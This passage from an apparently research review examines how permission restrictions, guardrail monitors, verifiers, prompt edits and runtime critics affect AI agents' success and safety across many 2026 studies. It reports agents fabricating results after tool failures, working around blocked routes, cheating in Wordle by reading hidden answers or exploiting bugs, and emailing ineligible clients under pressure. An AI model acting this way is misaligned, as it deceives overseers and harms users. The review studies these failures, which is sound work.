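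Most of the drop in success came from the 32 tasks whose reference solution the policy blocks, where the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50 tasks it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change that Davidovich and colleagues couldn't distinguish from noise. Those 50 tasks serve as a rough control group, and they make it unlikely that the overall drop is just variation between runs. The results also suggest an easy precaution, which is to replay known solutions under a new policy to see which tasks are at risk before running any agent.

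The restrictions affected success and cost differently across the pairs. Across all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%, from $46.20 to $123.49 for one pass through the benchmark.

Much of Grok's extra spending went to tasks it could not have completed. Subtracting the costs for the 82 solvable tasks from the totals shows that the seven impossible ones cost Grok $1.28 under the open policy and $47.85 under the strictest. Claude Sonnet 5's spending on the same seven rose only from $9.63 to $13.18. Grok had the highest success rate of the twelve under the strictest policy, so a developer who compared only success rates would choose it and pay a lot for work on impossible tasks.

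### Rebuilt tools and misplaced results

To see how a restriction raises costs, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex on two tasks, 100 times each under the open policy and 100 times each under the strictest. When the task was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, success stayed near 84% but the median cost rose 2.9-fold. On the other task, which involved an older machine-learning library called Caffe, the median cost tripled and success fell from 90% to 29%.

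The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and traced the added cost in 97% of them to workarounds, in which the agent gave up on the blocked route and rebuilt the missing tools from source code or looked for substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones. If average costs rose as much as the medians, each success on the Caffe task became about nine times as expensive. These runs fit the hypothesis that a blocked agent keeps its goal and pursues it by a harder method.

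Repeated attempts at blocked operations probably added to the delay. Among runs with complete logs under the strictest policy, those that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 denied requests, while those that hit a limit on administrator rights averaged 1.4 denials. But package installers often retry failed downloads automatically, so the agent didn't necessarily choose to make each request.

A workaround can also produce something that only the agent that made it can use. One task required agents to install a statistics package and estimate some quantities with it. Under the strictest policy, the estimates were right in 34 of 36 runs, but every run failed. Each agent had installed the package in a location that only its own script used, so a new session couldn't find it. Under the open policy, 88.9% of runs passed. The failure under the strictest policy is real, because a colleague who needed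 the package would have had the same trouble as the grader.

Other failures occurred because the automatic checks on five tasks required a detail that the policy blocked and the task itself didn't require, such as a particular installation path. Davidovich and colleagues widened these checks and used the new versions under all three policies. On a task to build the SQLite database, success under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% under the open policy. On a task that involved writing a statistical sampler, it rose from 0% to 19.4%. The other three scores didn't change.

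The outcome table above appears to use the widened checks. Averaging the pairs' scores under the original checks gives a success rate of 63.9% instead of 65.1%, so faulty grading would have made the restrictions look 1.2 percentage points worse. One grader also wrongly passed 13 runs of a task that was impossible because the file it required was on a blocked website. Those runs submitted the expected number, which the models may have memorised.

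In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) studied invented answers more directly by injecting faults into the tools of four agents that worked with files, databases and web requests. When the system denied permission, 78.1% of runs ended without a claimed result, usually because the agent reported the problem. In another 15.3%, the agent stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and in 6.6% it reached the right answer. When a tool returned only part of the data with no error message, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication.

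A further experiment kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and varied only what the tool returned. Fabrication occurred in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. A restriction that silently filters what an agent can see may therefore cause more false answers than one that openly refuses, although this experiment simulated faults and didn't test a security policy.

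Benchmarks also differ on whether a workaround counts as a success. Terminal-Bench passes any run that leaves the computer in the required state. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, fails an agent that works around a broken but necessary tool and presents the result as complete. The same run could therefore count as a recovery under Terminal-Bench's rule and as a new failure under *AgentAbstain*'s.

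The largest gap in *Permission Denied* is that Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the restrictions but not the harm the restrictions prevented. They have no count of leaks or damaged systems under the open policy, so their results can't show whether the restrictions were worthwhile.

### A guardrail that changed three runs

In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) counted harm as well as lost successes. They built 45 tasks for an agent that operates a desktop computer by adapting 40 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They kept the user's request the same but added something to the computer that a careless agent could damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history worth keeping. Every task had a safe solution, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete the original version of each.

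The guardrail was another model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. If it blocked an action, it gave a reason and the agent could propose another. The run ended after three blocked proposals in a row.

Without the guardrail, 28 of the 45 runs (62.2%) finished safely and 17 (37.8%) finished the job but broke a safety condition. With it, the number that finished safely was still 28, while 15 (33.3%) finished unsafely and the guardrail halted 2 (4.4%). Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also describe the runs that changed in enough detail to fill in a transition table.

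| Without guardrail | Safe with it | Unsafe with it | Halted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 27 | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 15 | 1 | 17 |
| Total | 28 | 15 | 2 | 45 |

The figure stayed at 62.2% because one recovery offset one disruption. The guardrail caused both halts, since nothing else could halt a run. It may not have caused the recovery, because each task ran only once with the guardrail and once without it, and simply rerunning the task might also have turned an unsafe run into a safe one.

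The guardrail had few side effects, but it prevented little. In a separate test of 324 examples, it judged 79.9% of actions correctly, but only 50.0% of those taken from the tasks with added hazards. A guardrail that recognised more danger would step in more often, and these 45 runs give little idea of how many safe runs it would halt.

### After a rejection

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied a check that stepped in much more often. The experiments used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or an online shop under written company rules. One rule requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing an order. Two small open-weight models each attempted 165 tasks three times in each of three designs, for 2,970 runs in total.

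In the plain design, the agent's tool calls ran immediately. In a design called Triad, the same model also wrote a plan and acted as a verifier that could reject each call. Triad-Safety added the company's rules to the verifier's instructions. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the agent's last proposal so the run could continue.

A run succeeded if it left the right data in the company's records, and it was a safe success if the agent also broke no rules. The table compares the plain design with Triad-Safety.

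| Model and setting | Success, plain | Safe success, plain | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

The highest rate of safe success in the study was 5.3%, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks in the Triad design. In 150 runs, safe successes rose from 1 in the plain design to 8 in the Triad design, while unsafe successes fell from 42 to 31. The verifier improved safety here, but four fewer runs succeeded overall.

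Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped up to 94.1% of unsafe calls, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where nearly all of that model's successes in the shop were still unsafe. The rule that accepts a proposal after three rejections can't explain this, because only 28 runs in the study triggered it. More likely, the verifier missed many of the violations that a later audit found. Most of these involved customer or order identifiers that the agent had made up, which Sah and colleagues note are hard for a verifier reading text to distinguish from real ones.

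They also report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative and looped or stalled. But more than 95% of the 2,414 streaks of rejections contained only one rejection, so the agent's next proposal usually passed. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. Because these models failed most tasks even without a rejection, their low success rate after one is weak evidence that the rejection caused the failure. The extra token use is a much clearer drawback.

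A stronger agent may make better use of feedback. In *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), guardrails checked each tool call for invalid arguments, skipped steps and irrelevant calls, then explained any problem to the agent. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and only 2 of 429 successes into failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, graded the answers and powered the guardrails, so the test may favour the guardrails. They also targeted ordinary mistakes, which an agent can often correct while keeping the same plan, whereas an agent whose whole plan breaks a rule needs a different one.

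*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) examines what happens when a check blocks actions but nobody has told the agent what its job permits. In the simulation, an agent at a small Hong Kong investment firm sends quarterly updates to clients. Recipients must be current clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to marketing, so only 14 of the 415 contacts are eligible. A manager sends six messages pressing the agent to reach more people. The system prompt describes the agent's job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

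Voroshilov then added three controls. One states the approved purpose in every turn, another blocks searches for ineligible contacts, and a third checks each email before it goes out. A log also recorded the agent's actions but did not affect its behaviour. Each row of the table covers 15 runs.

| Controls | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed ineligible people | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
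| None | 15 | 13 | 12–127 |
| Check before sending | 15 | 0 | 38–51 |
| Purpose, search limit and check | 0 | 0 | 19–25 |

When the only control was a check before sending, the agent tried to send between 2 and 12 forbidden emails per run, and the check blocked them all. Two of these runs reached none of the eligible people. With the full set of controls, the agent took about half as many steps, and 13 of the 15 runs reached exactly the 14 eligible people.

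The difference in steps can't be attributed to the stated purpose alone, because the slower runs also lacked the search limit. Voroshilov isolated the purpose by adding it to the check while leaving the search unrestricted. In that comparison, 11 runs still searched too widely, but none attempted a forbidden email. Stating the purpose was not enough without enforcement, since 4 of 15 runs still emailed ineligible people under the same pressure when the ordinary system prompt gave the purpose and nothing enforced it.

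All of these runs with controls used one model and one fictional firm. Voroshilov scored the results himself, and he has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The agents in *Permission Denied* also had to infer the rules from error messages. Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether explaining the policy in advance would have reduced the lost time.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

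Defenders of restrictions can reply that these drawbacks are small compared with the harm the restrictions prevent. Without controls, Voroshilov's agent emailed up to 220 people, and in the worst run 131 of them had given no demonstrable consent. Under Hong Kong law, marketing to people without consent is punishable by up to three years in prison. The check before sending was slow and twice kept the agent from getting anything done, but it prevented every unlawful email, and most firms would accept that tradeoff.

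A simple calculation shows how rare a severe failure can be and still justify a restriction. Suppose the restriction lowers the chance of a harmful act by *r* per run, lowers the chance of success by *s* and adds *c* to the cost of a run. If the harm would cost *H* and a completed task is worth *V*, the restriction pays for itself when

*rH* > *sV* + *c*.

Davidovich and colleagues found an average *s* of 0.074 on solvable tasks under their strictest policy. The policy added about $0.30 to Claude Opus 4.8's cost per solvable task, which can serve as *c*. If a completed task is worth, say, $50, the right side is $4. If the harmful act would cost $1 million, the policy needs to prevent only one such act per 250,000 runs.

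This argument is weakest at *r*, because a severe harm doesn't prove that a particular restriction prevents it. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. The defence derives a plan from the user's request and rejects tool calls outside it. In replayed runs of an older agent, it removed about 93% of successful attacks. At least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, and the leanest version tested blocked 8.8% of them.

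In a small trial, a different agent with no defence followed the hidden instructions in none of 20 runs. The defence would have prevented nothing in those runs, but could still have blocked legitimate work. Twenty runs are too few to call the agent safe, since an agent that follows hidden instructions as much as 14% of the time could produce the same result. They do show that a firm can't assume the 93% figure applies to whichever agent it uses.

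Tighter security doesn't always mean more lost work. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences with tool calls that a task didn't need and measured the share each defence would allow, weighted by the harm the calls could do. Two defences allowed almost the same share, differing by less than 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the share of legitimate tasks completed was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly tighter one.

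How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness may depend on whether it takes account of the task. *SkillScope* (2026) restricted "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It allowed a risky action only when the current task required and authorised it. The number of actions that exceeded what the task needed fell from 279 to 31, and all 249 legitimate tasks in the test still worked. Removing the risky actions altogether made the skills substantially less useful.

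## Experiments that change the prompt

Rewording the prompt is often the quickest fix a developer can make. Like a restriction, an instruction in the system prompt applies to every run, but a developer can limit mid-run warnings to runs that are already going wrong.

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, traced a large drop in an agent's pass rate to one added sentence. The agent edits spreadsheets for SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark whose grader accepts a cell only if it exactly matches the expected value. In one arm of the experiment, an editor agent revised the spreadsheet agent's prompt and code in rounds without seeing any of its runs. The first round raised the pass rate from 0.41 to 0.80. In the second round, the editor told the agent to write its best estimate whenever it was unsure, because "an approximate value is better than a missing one", and the pass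 rate fell to 0.58.

Some answer cells in SpreadsheetBench should stay empty, and approximate values get no credit. Manglik and colleagues describe 13 disruptions between the first and second rounds. In 12 of them, the agent filled a cell that should have been empty with a space, the text "N/A" or an invented value. It had passed these tasks before by leaving the cells empty, so the new instruction caused the failures.

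The 13 disruptions can't account for the whole drop, since a 22-point drop on about 100 test tasks requires at least 22 disruptions. They may come from a smaller validation set, where the pass rate fell from 0.72 to 0.56. Manglik and colleagues don't report removing the sentence and rerunning the agent, so other edits from the same round may have contributed. Still, 12 of the 13 failures had the same unusual form, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

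Whether such an instruction helps depends on how often a blank is the right answer. Suppose a share *b* of the cells the agent is unsure about should be empty, and its guesses for the others are exactly right with probability *g*. Leaving every unsure cell empty gets *b* of them right, while guessing gets (1 − *b*)*g* right. Guessing is better only if

(1 − *b*)*g* > *b*.

If a fifth of the unsure cells should be empty, the guesses must be exactly right more than a quarter of the time. A developer who reads only failed runs can't estimate *b*, because most of the correct blanks are in runs that passed.

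A similar accident happened on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. The editor added a planning step, and the agent began to submit plans instead of answers. In this arm the editor received a report on the agent's runs after each round, and removed the step after the next report identified the problem. In the spreadsheet arm without reports, the pass rate was still 0.58 after another round. But reports don't prevent bad edits. In another spreadsheet arm with reports, the validation score fell from 0.86 to 0.68 in one round and then recovered only to 0.78.

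### Test-first instructions and empty patches

An instruction can also lead an agent to submit nothing. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, wanted to stop a coding agent from breaking tests that had passed before it changed the code. They ran Qwen3-Coder 30B on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three prompts. The first was an ordinary prompt. The second added test-first instructions to write tests before fixing the bug. The third kept those instructions and added a map showing which existing tests cover which source files, so the agent could run the relevant tests and repair any damage.

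| Out of 100 tasks | Ordinary prompt | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patch that didn't fix the bug | 55 | 44 | 45 |
| Empty patch | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Existing tests broken, in total | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |

With the map, the agent broke 72% fewer tests than with the ordinary prompt, but it fixed two fewer bugs and submitted nearly twice as many empty patches. Test-first instructions alone left the number of fixed bugs unchanged and increased the number of broken tests by 42%.

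Alonso and colleagues interpret the extra empty patches as caution, saying the agent held back when the map showed a risk. But test-first instructions alone produced almost as many empty patches, so the map is probably not the cause. The longer procedure may instead have used up the agent's 15 minutes or its 32,000-token context window. Alonso and colleagues also suggest that the instructions left too little room for code the model needed. The evidence on prompt length is mixed, however, because a shorter prompt without the map lowered the share of bugs fixed from 30% to 20% in an earlier test.

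Two tasks account for 390 of the 407 tests that the map appeared to keep from breaking. In one, the agent broke all 322 existing tests with the ordinary prompt and only 12 with the map. But it broke only 4 with test-first instructions alone, so it didn't need the map to avoid breaking most of them. In the other task, the agent broke all 80 tests with the ordinary prompt and none with the map, because it submitted an empty patch.

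The apparent harm from test-first instructions alone is just as fragile. Alonso and colleagues list five tasks with severe damage. Excluding them leaves 156 broken tests with the ordinary prompt, 112 with test-first instructions and 143 with the map. The ranking therefore depends on five tasks, each run once per prompt, although dropping the worst cases after seeing the results isn't a fair way to rank the prompts.

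The share of non-empty patches that broke at least one test did not fall either. It was 30.2% with the ordinary prompt and 33.3% with each of the others. If the map helped, it prevented a few very damaging patches rather than making damage less common.

In a follow-up with another model and harness, Alonso and colleagues tried the map on 25 tasks. Empty patches fell from 15 to 8, and fixed bugs rose from 6 to 8, with four newly fixed and two no longer fixed. They attribute the two losses to chance variation, which could also explain some of the gains. Empty patches had risen in the first experiment, so a side effect measured with one model and harness may not carry over to another.

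### Instructions not to cheat

Some prompt changes are meant to stop an agent from succeeding in the wrong way. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) presents text games built with deliberate opportunities to cheat. In Wordle, for example, the agent has to guess a secret five-letter word, but it can also search a file system where one file contains the answer. It can also exploit a bug in the game's source code that fills in the missing letters of a short guess with letters from the secret word. Software records each use of either cheat, so nobody has to judge from the trajectory whether the agent cheated.

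Roth and colleagues tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, with ten games for each combination of model, game and type of prompt. One type of prompt only asked the agent to win. Another also told it to follow the rules, and a third forbade cheating and unintended behaviour. All five models cheated less as the instructions became stricter, but the ban did not eliminate cheating.

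Part of the drop may come from clarifying what counts as cheating. The basic prompt tells the agent it has access to the file system but doesn't say that reading the answer file is off limits. The software also counts an agent as cheating if it opens that file out of curiosity.

A ban could in principle make one cheat rarer and another more common. Both cheats were available in these games, but Roth and colleagues report only a combined rate for each type of prompt, so their results can't show whether the mix changed. In one trajectory, Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing Wordle, noticed the bug with short guesses and rejected it as against the rules, then began looking into where the game stored the secret word. This suggests how a shift could happen, but one trajectory can't show that a ban causes such switches, and Roth and colleagues don't say which prompt the model had received.

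The two kinds of cheating vary separately from one model to another. In a wider test of twelve models, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of trajectories. Grok 4.1 Fast read hidden solutions in 56.3% of trajectories and exploited bugs in 32%. The software already logs each cheat by type, so reporting the types separately for each prompt would take little extra work.

An effective ban may also make the agent look worse. Reading the hidden solution reliably helped agents win, so an agent that stops doing it should win less often. In a transition table based on wins alone, those lost wins would appear as disruptions caused by the ban. Counting wins by cheating as failures, both before and after the change, avoids this mistake.

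Pressure had less effect than the rules did. Roth and colleagues told some agents that another model would replace them if they lost, and the rate of cheating changed little. The Claude and Gemini models cheated less under more pressure.

### Correction examples in a four-part agent

Instead of stating a rule, a developer can show the model examples of its past errors alongside the correct answers. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, tested where in an agent such examples help. Their agent handles customer requests to the online shop in τ-bench by calling one model four times, each time with a different prompt:

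- The query rewriter restates the customer's request.
- The planner identifies what the customer wants and extracts details such as order numbers.
- The router chooses a tool and fills in its arguments.
- The response generator writes the reply after the tool has run.

The experiment covers only the agent's first action on each request. To score it, a judge model compared each of the four outputs with a reference output from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gave the error a severity *s* between 0 and 0.99. Yoon and Kim combined the four severities into a failure index,

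*F* = −Σ ln(1 − *s*),

where lower is better. A severity of 0 adds nothing, 0.5 adds 0.69 and 0.95 adds 3.0, so one severe error counts for more than several mild ones. With GPT-4o mini, the index averaged 1.87 when the agent chose the right first tool and 4.69 when it didn't.

Yoon and Kim looked for the module most to blame by replacing one module's output at a time with the reference, rerunning the later modules and measuring how far the index fell. Over 500 requests with GPT-4o mini, the average fall was 0.357 for the query rewriter, 0.817 for the planner, 1.018 for the router and 0.589 for the response generator. Replacing the router's output also caused the largest fall with Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B. Part of each fall is automatic, because inserting the reference removes that module's own severity from the sum. A module with severe errors can therefore get a lot of blame even if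 those errors do little damage in later modules.

Yoon and Kim then added five correction examples to one module's prompt at a time without changing its instructions. Each example contained an input, the wrong output and the reference output. They tested the result on separate requests, 111 for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout and 49 for Qwen3-32B.

| | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
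| Change in index, examples in query rewriter | −0.191 | −0.659 | −0.402 |
| Change in index, examples in router | +0.243 | +0.683 | −0.013 |
| Right first tool, no examples | 37.8% | 44.9% | 42.3% |
| Right first tool, examples in query rewriter | 44.1% | 44.9% | 53.2% |
| Right first tool, examples in router | 33.3% | 24.5% | not reported |

The router was the module most responsible for failures, but adding examples to it made two of the models worse and barely affected the third. Adding examples to the query rewriter lowered the index on all three. The difference between the two placements was statistically significant for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B. Taken by itself, the improvement from adding examples to the query rewriter was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

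The planner also comes before the router, but examples there changed the index by only about −0.05 on the two models tested. A general recommendation to patch upstream of the problem would therefore be too broad.

### Did later modules adapt to the router's errors?

Yoon and Kim explain the harm with a hypothesis they call the "linguistic contract". They propose that each module adapts to the typical output of the module before it, including its errors. A patch that corrects those errors would then give the next module unfamiliar input and lower its performance. Nushi and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their captioning system, but Yoon and Kim use a single model for all the modules.

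In one example, a customer wants to cancel one order and change the address on another. The planner labels the request a modification. The reference label is cancellation, and the router still chooses to cancel. Yoon and Kim take such cases as signs that the later modules have learned to compensate for the planner's tendencies. The router might equally have responded to the word "cancel" in the details it received.

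Their main evidence compares three models. They gave the router perfect input and checked whether its new output led to a better score than its old one. It did in 98.2% of requests with GPT-4o mini, 96.0% with Qwen3-32B and none with Llama 4 Scout. The router examples harmed only the first two models. But three models are very few, and the measure shows only that a router makes use of better input, not that the response generator depends on the router's mistakes.

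Adaptation would show more directly if cleaner output from a module made the final result worse. With GPT-4o mini, this happened at the router in only 2 of 500 requests and at the planner in 40. Replacing the router's output with the reference also helped a great deal, lowering the index by 2.007 on GPT-4o mini and 1.795 on Llama 4 Scout. These comparisons count against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because the index automatically falls when the router's output is cleaner.

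Tool choice is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the judge. When its prompt included the examples, the router chose the right tool for about 5 fewer of 111 requests using GPT-4o mini and 10 fewer of 49 using Qwen3-32B. The hypothesis describes a router that improves while later modules don't adjust, but here the router itself got worse, and adaptation isn't needed to explain that.

The examples may have misled the router. All five showed severe errors in choosing a tool, which may have made the router too likely to switch tools. They also came from requests unlike those in the test. GPT-4o mini chose the wrong tool in only 12 of the 500 requests (2.4%) that supplied the examples, but in 62% of the test requests. Qwen3-32B received examples of GPT-4o mini's mistakes instead of its own.

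Other repairs to the router, such as rewriting its instructions or running it on a stronger model, left the index almost unchanged. If later modules depended on the router's usual errors, the stronger model should also have caused harm, provided it made fewer of those errors.

The measurements also have limits. When a second judge model rescored 50 requests, its agreement with the first judge on the router's errors was only 0.128, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the other modules, agreement was between 0.657 and 0.717. Yoon and Kim attribute the low figure to most router scores being close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to agree on. The experiment also covers only one shop and relatively weak models. Still, the examples likely did harm, whatever the mechanism, because correct tool choices fell.

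### When a correction reaches other tasks

A correction based on one failure can also help with others. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) measured how far the benefit spreads and what the correction makes worse. In the first study, the small model Qwen3-4B answered 180 reasoning questions in six categories while following a short set of instructions. The model was then given one question it had got wrong, along with its response and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

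The experiment had two starting points. One was a plain set of three instructions, and the other added bad rules, such as rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten and writing counts as words. The table gives approximate averages per revision.

| Out of 180 questions | Plain instructions | Instructions with bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the revision | 143 | 96 |
| Recoveries | 10 | 21 |
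| Disruptions | 44 | 11 |
| Change in score | −19.0 points | +5.4 points |

With the plain instructions, revisions had a 51.9% success rate on the question that the model had seen and a 27.4% success rate on its other failures. They were not detectably better at fixing failures in the same category as that question than failures elsewhere. With the bad rules, revisions fixed other failures in the same category 21.1 percentage points more often than failures elsewhere, because one bad rule had caused many failures and a single edit could fix them all.

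The model gave a different answer in 42% of the disruptions from the plain instructions. The other 58% concerned the form of the answer. The model reached the length limit before answering (30% of all disruptions), used another format (16%) or left out the answer line (12%). The original instructions included a line telling the model to reason briefly and finish with its answer in a fixed form. Revisions that kept this line lost 4.9 points on average, while those that changed it lost 26.0. More lenient grading and a longer limit cut the overall loss from 19.0 points to 9.8.

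In the second study, He put the instructions about length and format where the model couldn't edit them. When Qwen3-4B started from plain instructions, its revisions then lowered its accuracy on new questions by only 0.2 to 1.0 points. Other parts of the setup also changed, so protecting those instructions may not be the only reason the drop was so small.

The better an agent already is, the more easily a revision can do net harm. Suppose it passes *P* tasks and fails *F*, and a revision repairs a share *ρ* of the failures and breaks a share *β* of the successes. The revision raises the score only if

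*ρF* > *βP*.

The revisions to the plain instructions repaired 28% of 37 failures but broke 31% of the 143 correct answers, far more than the roughly 7% that would have cancelled out the repairs. With the bad rules, the revisions repaired 25% of 84 failures and broke 11% of the 96 correct answers, which was below the break-even point of 22%.

The model can be shown a failure and still misidentify its cause. Twelve revisions followed a failure caused by the rule to write counts as words, and none of them undid the rule's effect. In six cases, the model's diagnosis was that the agent had not followed the rule, but the agent had followed it exactly, answering "five" where the grader expected "5". Two of the twelve revisions stated the rule more firmly.

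The second study also included a tool-using agent that answered questions about a shop's records by writing short programs that called a library of helper functions. The editing model could rewrite both the functions and the instructions. Some versions of the library contained planted bugs that affected several kinds of question. Here, the editing model fixed the answer to a given question about as often when it was shown a similar failure as when it was shown that same question. Showing it a different kind of failure helped much less.

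When the editing model could change only the relevant function or the instructions, accuracy on new questions rose by 11.2 points, while about 5% of previously correct answers became wrong. The experiment used knowledge of the bug, which a developer may lack, to choose which function to open for editing. The version without planted bugs still gained 9.8 points, because mistakes such as comparing dollars with cents had been causing many failures at once.

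## Experiments that correct the agent during a run

Unlike a new system prompt, correction during a run can leave runs that are going well unchanged, if the harness can identify them. In a common design, a second model, called a critic, reads the trajectory so far and estimates the chance that the run will fail. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the harness undoes the agent's last action or adds a warning to its context, and the agent continues.

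*AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that checks the run after each tool result and each message, averages recent scores so that one odd step doesn't trigger a correction, and picks the least disruptive response. The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (2026) stops a run instead of correcting it, which saves tokens but can't rescue a failing task.

### How often an agent must fail before correction helps

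Correction can rescue a failing run or spoil a good one. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple way to work out which effect is larger. Suppose the agent alone fails a share *p* of its tasks. Correction turns a share *r* of those failures into successes (the recovery rate) and a share *d* of the successes into failures (the disruption rate). Recoveries then make up *pr* of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

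*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*.

The change is positive when *pr* > (1 − *p*)*d*. Moving both terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so correction helps only if

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*).

This is the same comparison that determined whether revised instructions raised an agent's score, but with rates instead of counts. If recovery and disruption are equally likely, the threshold is 50%, so correction hurts any agent that succeeds more often than it fails.

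Vasudev and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Without correction, the model Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of them. Correction rescued about 12% of its failures and spoiled about 56% of its successes, so the failure rate above which correction helps is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. Correction helped even though it spoiled more than half of the successes, because the model had succeeded on only about 11% of the tasks.

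The measured gain in this pilot was 4.7 points. That matches the formula's result, but the formula is calculated from the same outcomes, so testing it requires using the pilot's rates to predict results on other tasks. On the full set of 202 household tasks, the agent alone failed 94.2% of the time, so the pilot's rates imply a gain of about 8 points. Undoing actions gained at most 2.1 points and warnings gained at most 2.8. The pilot's rates therefore predicted the right direction but overestimated the gain. The pilot's disruption rate was based on very little data, since an 11% success rate on 50 tasks is only five or six successes per run through the set.

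### A critic that could predict failure but not prevent it

The critic in this experiment was a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs. On tasks it had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94, which means it had a 94% chance of giving a higher failure score to a random example from a failed run than to a random example from a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5.

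Vasudev and colleagues paired the critic with three agents on three benchmarks. HotPotQA's questions require combining facts from several sources, and GAIA's research tasks involve web browsing and other tools. The critic could step in up to three times per run. The ranges in the table cover four versions, in which the harness either undid the action or added a warning, with or without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence.

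| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
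| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version of the critic improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even with the best version of the critic, MiniMax-M2.1, a large model, fell from 64% to about 38% on HotPotQA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect changes of at least 4 points, so this gain is much weaker evidence than the large losses.

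The fall for MiniMax-M2.1 was also an error shift. The share of HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, as the agent kept revising until it ran out of steps. Subtracting successes and missing answers from the total leaves about 33% wrong answers without the critic and 15–19% with it. The critic therefore roughly halved wrong answers, but it left so many runs without an answer that far fewer succeeded.

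All the disruptions in the paper's analysis occurred on tasks that the agent alone solved within its first two steps. One task was to give a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that means "ghost man". Qwen-3-8B alone immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo", but after three corrections it answered in Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling. Another task was to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. The agent alone answered correctly, but when corrected, it searched instead. The search triggered another correction, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

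Leaving the first few steps alone did not make the agent more successful than it was without a critic. When the harness allowed corrections only after step 5, Qwen-3-8B scored 53.0% on HotPotQA, about as good as the critic's best setting but below the 57.0% it scored without a critic. On the household tasks, the same rule eliminated the critic's gain. Success was 5.8% with late warnings, the same as without a critic, and 4.3% when the harness undid late actions.

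### Why good predictions didn't help

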